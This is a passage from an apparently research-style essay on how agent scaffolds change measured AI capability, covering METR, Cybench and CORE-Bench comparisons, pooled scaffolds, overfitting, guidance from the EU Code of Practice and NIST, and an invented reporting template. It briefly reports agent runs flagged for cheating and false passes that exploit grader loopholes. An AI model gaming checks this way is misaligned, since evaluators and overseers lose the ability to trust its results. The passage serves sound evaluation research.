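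Chance inflates the smallest gaps, because the highest and lowest of three scores will usually differ even if the scaffolds are identical. If every Level 2 question were a coin flip, the gap for three identical scaffolds would average about five points. GPT-5.5's six-point gap is therefore weak evidence that its scaffold mattered much.

Other comparisons have found little difference. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that METR's software is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex", so its chart misses progress that came from better scaffolds. A reply pointed out that METR had tested both products.

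METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest rated. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result slightly favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

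METR checked some obvious ways the test could have been unfair to the commercial products. It corrected a grader that had rejected right answers over extra spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. The products still had some disadvantages. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a nonexistent user, and better instructions might have kept it working. Developers also built these products for people who check on the work, while METR's agents work alone.

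METR's result is good evidence that its usual scaffolds are not much worse than the commercial ones for these two models. It is weaker evidence against the premise that the scaffold changes *which* tasks a model solves, because two scaffolds can have the same time horizon and solve different tasks. Similarly, Opus 4.5 solved 32 CORE-Bench tasks in each of two scaffolds but 38 in the two combined.

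Pass rates also differed little in the Terminal-Bench Pro comparison, by eight points or less. According to Starace, a study by Gringras of six leading models found that scaffolds had little effect on safety benchmark results once the question format was held constant.

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for a general pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's public results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from the leaderboard's general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that falling prices would take about two years to give the same saving.

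They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first account for the benchmark and the price of each run, then measure how much more variation they can explain by adding either the model or the scaffold. This probably favours scaffolds, because stronger models tend to cost more, so the price already captures part of the difference between models. The result also depends on which models and scaffolds were on the leaderboard. For instance, including a baseline scaffold without tools would have made the others look far better.

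The effect of a scaffold differs by model and by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. METR's preliminary results show the same pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

### A poor fit or complementary strengths

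When another scaffold solves tasks that the tested one misses, the cause may be that the tested scaffold suits the model badly. One good replacement then recovers most of the loss. Alternatively, several good scaffolds may each solve tasks that the others miss, and only a pool reveals the full total. Let s be the number of tasks solved in the tested scaffold, b the number in the best single scaffold and U the union. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

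U − s = (b − s) + (U − b)

One replacement would recover the first part, and pooling would add the second on top of that. The next table gives both parts for three of the earlier pools, assuming the evaluator had tested only the lowest-scoring scaffold.

| Pool | Tested scaffold | Best single | Union | Recovered by one replacement | Added by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, alias2-mini | 7 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 2 |
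| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o | 102 | 147 | 184 | 45 | 37 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 2.2 points | 9.0 points |

On Cybench, an evaluator who tested only CAI would have missed ten challenges, and switching to Claude Code or Codex would have recovered eight of them. On CORE-Bench, testing GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would similarly have understated its capability. It scored 51.3% in that scaffold, while Opus 4.6 scored 100%. On CyberGym, switching to any other single scaffold would not have helped much.

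The gain from pooling scaffolds may not come from their being complementary, since more attempts also raise the total. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the same scaffold could therefore solve many tasks that a single run misses.

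The objection is right about the cause, but a single score still understates what the model can do. If the model fails a task on its first try and solves it on its third in the same scaffold, the first result understates what it can do in three tries. The evaluator should therefore run the same scaffold more times instead of adding more scaffolds.

A larger compute budget per run may be another remedy. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, The Decoder reported, and newer models gained more than older ones. An evaluator who finds that a second scaffold performs better should first check whether it simply used more tokens.

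The set of available scaffolds also grows. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks among the developments that can justify retesting a model. A score that was close to the model's limit in January may understate that limit by June, even though the model is the same.

### When a score is too high

A measured score isn't necessarily a lower bound on capability. Lucky runs and false passes can push it above what the model would reliably achieve. Tuning a scaffold to the benchmark can also do this, because some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks of the same kind.

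Suppose a developer adjusts a scaffold until a model passes 70% of a benchmark's tasks, but the model then passes only 55% of new tasks of the same kind. With an untuned scaffold, it passes 60% of both. The tuned scaffold scores ten points higher on the benchmark but five points lower on new tasks. The model did pass 70% of the benchmark's tasks, but that figure overestimates its general ability at such work. An evaluator who picks the best of several scaffolds by benchmark score is likely to pick the tuned one.

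Several scaffolds in this literature may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues report that CORE-Agent's instructions direct it specifically towards the kind of task in CORE-Bench. They also dropped a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because its built-in examples leaked data that invalidated the results. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist scaffolds in their analysis may also be overfitted, which would exaggerate the advantage of switching.

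As with choosing a subset, the standard protection is to report the score on held-out tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. That would leave only seven to ten of the 33 Cybench challenges in the pooled runs for the final score, so a small benchmark may need a separate source of tuning tasks.

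METR's procedure follows the same principle. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run that configuration six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. People review any run that automatic checks flag for cheating, and the team checks that the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. It protects against a badly fitted scaffold and overfitting, but it gives the model no credit for tasks that only a different scaffold would have solved.

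Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of the runs where they compared settings. An evaluator who assumes that the most elaborate configuration is the strongest may therefore also understate the model's capability.

### Who could use the other scaffolds

A buyer and a safety evaluator need different numbers from the same solve table. The buyer will install one product. On Cybench, Codex solved 15 challenges for $1,713. The four-scaffold union includes two more, but they don't help a buyer who will run only Codex.

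A safety evaluator wants to know what the most capable relevant attacker could get the model to do. That attacker can switch scaffolds after a failure, and on many attack tasks can see whether an attempt worked. On those tasks, the combined successes of all the scaffolds fairly describe what the attacker could achieve, and a single scaffold's score understates it.

Most attackers may lack the skill or money to assemble a pool. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers who differ in technical ability, knowledge of the field and computing resources. Evaluators can similarly use a solve table to calculate union coverage for only the scaffolds that a given attacker could use.

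On Cybench, the four main scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, and the fifth, Mistral Vibe, raised the union to 18. An attacker limited to the three general coding products (Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe) could solve at least 17 of those 18 for $7,805. An attacker who also had the two security scaffolds, CAI and GCAI, could solve all 18, so the assumption about which scaffolds the attacker has changes the estimate by at most one challenge. The attacker's budget matters more. With $1,500, an attacker could afford only one of CAI, GCAI or Mistral Vibe and would solve at most ten challenges.

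A private scaffold may later become public. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and they argue that scaffolds may need protection much as model weights do. But a public model may refuse harmful requests that the tested version accepts. In its guidance, the International Network therefore asks evaluators to document whether such safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

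None of this measures how much the model helps a real person. An *uplift study* does, by comparing people who have the AI system with people who have, say, only an internet search. In November, NIST opened a draft on such evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. High union coverage with low uplift would suggest that people couldn't turn the model's ability into results, or that they could already do the work without it.

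### Rankings and absolute scores

Some users only need to know which model is better. If a scaffold lowered every model's score by ten points, it would understate every model's capability but leave their ranking unchanged. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings are more stable than scores when the scaffold changes. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

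Ndzomga's study aimed to save money by running agents on only part of a benchmark. In the test relevant to scaffolds, Ndzomga left out one scaffold at a time, chose a subset of tasks using results from the others, and used that subset to predict how agents in the omitted scaffold would score on the full benchmark. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the predictions put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They explained only 65% of the variation in the agents' actual scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga left out single agents instead of whole scaffolds. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average, but their order was still mostly right.

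The predicted ranking of agents in the omitted scaffold was based on those agents' own results on the chosen tasks. The test therefore shows that a subset of tasks chosen with some scaffolds can be used to rank agents in another, not that models keep their order when they all switch scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that second claim on the same leaderboard and found much less support for it. On GAIA, a pair of models kept the same order in both scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On CORE-Bench, models that ranked high in CORE-Agent tended to rank low in Claude Code. The best scaffold had also differed among the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Rankings held up well on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Someone who compares two models should therefore run both in the scaffold they intend to use, or in several.

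Rankings are also of little use to a safety evaluator who needs to know whether a model can carry out a certain attack at all. Ndzomga recommends running only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. This is efficient for ranking, because tasks that every past agent failed are unlikely to separate new ones, but those tasks are where a new capability would first appear. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

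### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of the official documents on elicitation. Developers can sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

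The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant part. Companies that sign must test their models with "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". Those methods must match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, which corresponds closely to the fourth premise above. Companies may adapt scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and the amount of computing per run, among other things. A developer who tested a model only in a scaffold known to suit it badly would have trouble meeting this standard. However, the summary doesn't specify a number of scaffolds, so one well-chosen scaffold might be enough.

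In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft described as preliminary and voluntary. It covers language models and agents. The International Network's document, published in July, notes that the NIST draft uses "performance optimisation" for what others call elicitation. The Network's document excludes agentic evaluations because scaffold design raises additional problems, but it describes most of its advice as relevant to them too.

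The Network's advice on records would nevertheless make pooled results much easier to interpret, because readers could tell whether an evaluator tried one scaffold or reported the best of twenty. The Network advises evaluators to list the settings they tried, including those they discarded, explain their final choice, and state how they combined several runs into one result. Under AISI's protocol, researchers should also report the experiments that failed to improve a model along with those that succeeded.

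Developers' reports vary in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute compared the published evidence for eight companies' models in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adjustments to computing resources it found included flexible token limits in security tests and results for five attempts per task in tests related to weapons. Five attempts are more informative than one, but if they all use the same scaffold, they don't measure what another scaffold would add.

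### A worked reporting template

An evaluator can report a pool in two short tables that let a buyer, a safety evaluator and a sceptic each find the number they need. The following example is invented. One model ran three times in each of three scaffolds on 200 tasks, and an earlier pilot on other tasks had identified B as the best scaffold. The runs produced six patterns of passes:

| Number of tasks | Passes in A | Passes in B | Passes in C |
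|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 30 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 12 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 9 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 63 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

B has 12 exclusive solves, C has six and A has none. Reviewers read the records of all 18, with help from an automatic checker of the kind Hamin and Edelman recommend, and find that one of B's and two of C's are false passes. The evaluator closes the loopholes and reruns those three tasks in every scaffold, and every run fails.

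The report's first table describes each scaffold separately, with scores after the review:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of one run on every task | $400 | $600 | $300 |
| Average score of a single run | 54.5% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| Tasks passed in at least one of three runs | 59.5% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Exclusive solves before review | 0 | 12 | 6 |
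| Exclusive solves after review | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The second table compares the pool with repeated runs of B. The costs leave out the review and its reruns.

| Strategy | Attempts per task | Cost | Coverage before review | Coverage after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B once | 1 | $600 | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| B twice | 2 | $1,200 | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| B three times | 3 | $1,800 | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| A, B and C once each | 3 | $1,300 | 66.4% | 65.2% |
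| A, B and C three times each | 9 | $3,900 | 68.5% | 67.0% |

The coverage of one run of each scaffold is an expected value based on the failure rates on each task. For example, on each of the 30 tasks in the second pattern, all three scaffolds fail with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 7%, so the pool is expected to solve 27.8 of them.

A report giving only the best single-run score and the union of all nine runs would show an 11-point gain before the review, most of it from extra attempts. With three attempts each, the pool beats B by 0.9 points before the review and by 0.2 after it, far too little to distinguish from chance on 200 tasks. The pool does somewhat better at similar cost, with 65.2% for $1,300 against 63.5% for $1,200, so its main advantage in this example is that A and C are cheap.

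The buyer of B should use 57.0%. A safety evaluator concerned about attackers who can try all three scaffolds repeatedly should use 67.0%, provided that a random check of the tasks with several passes finds no more false passes. Even 67.0% is a lower bound on what those attackers could do, because a fourth scaffold or a tenth run might solve some of the remaining tasks.

Below the tables, the evaluator should state the model version, its reasoning setting, the limits on each run, whether safeguards were on, and which tasks were used to tune the scaffolds. It also helps to show how much each score rose over the last part of the budget. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough when more spending barely changes it, but that evaluators need a measure that includes spending when the score is still climbing. The report should come with the task-by-task solve table, so that readers can recalculate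 the union for whichever scaffolds they consider realistic.
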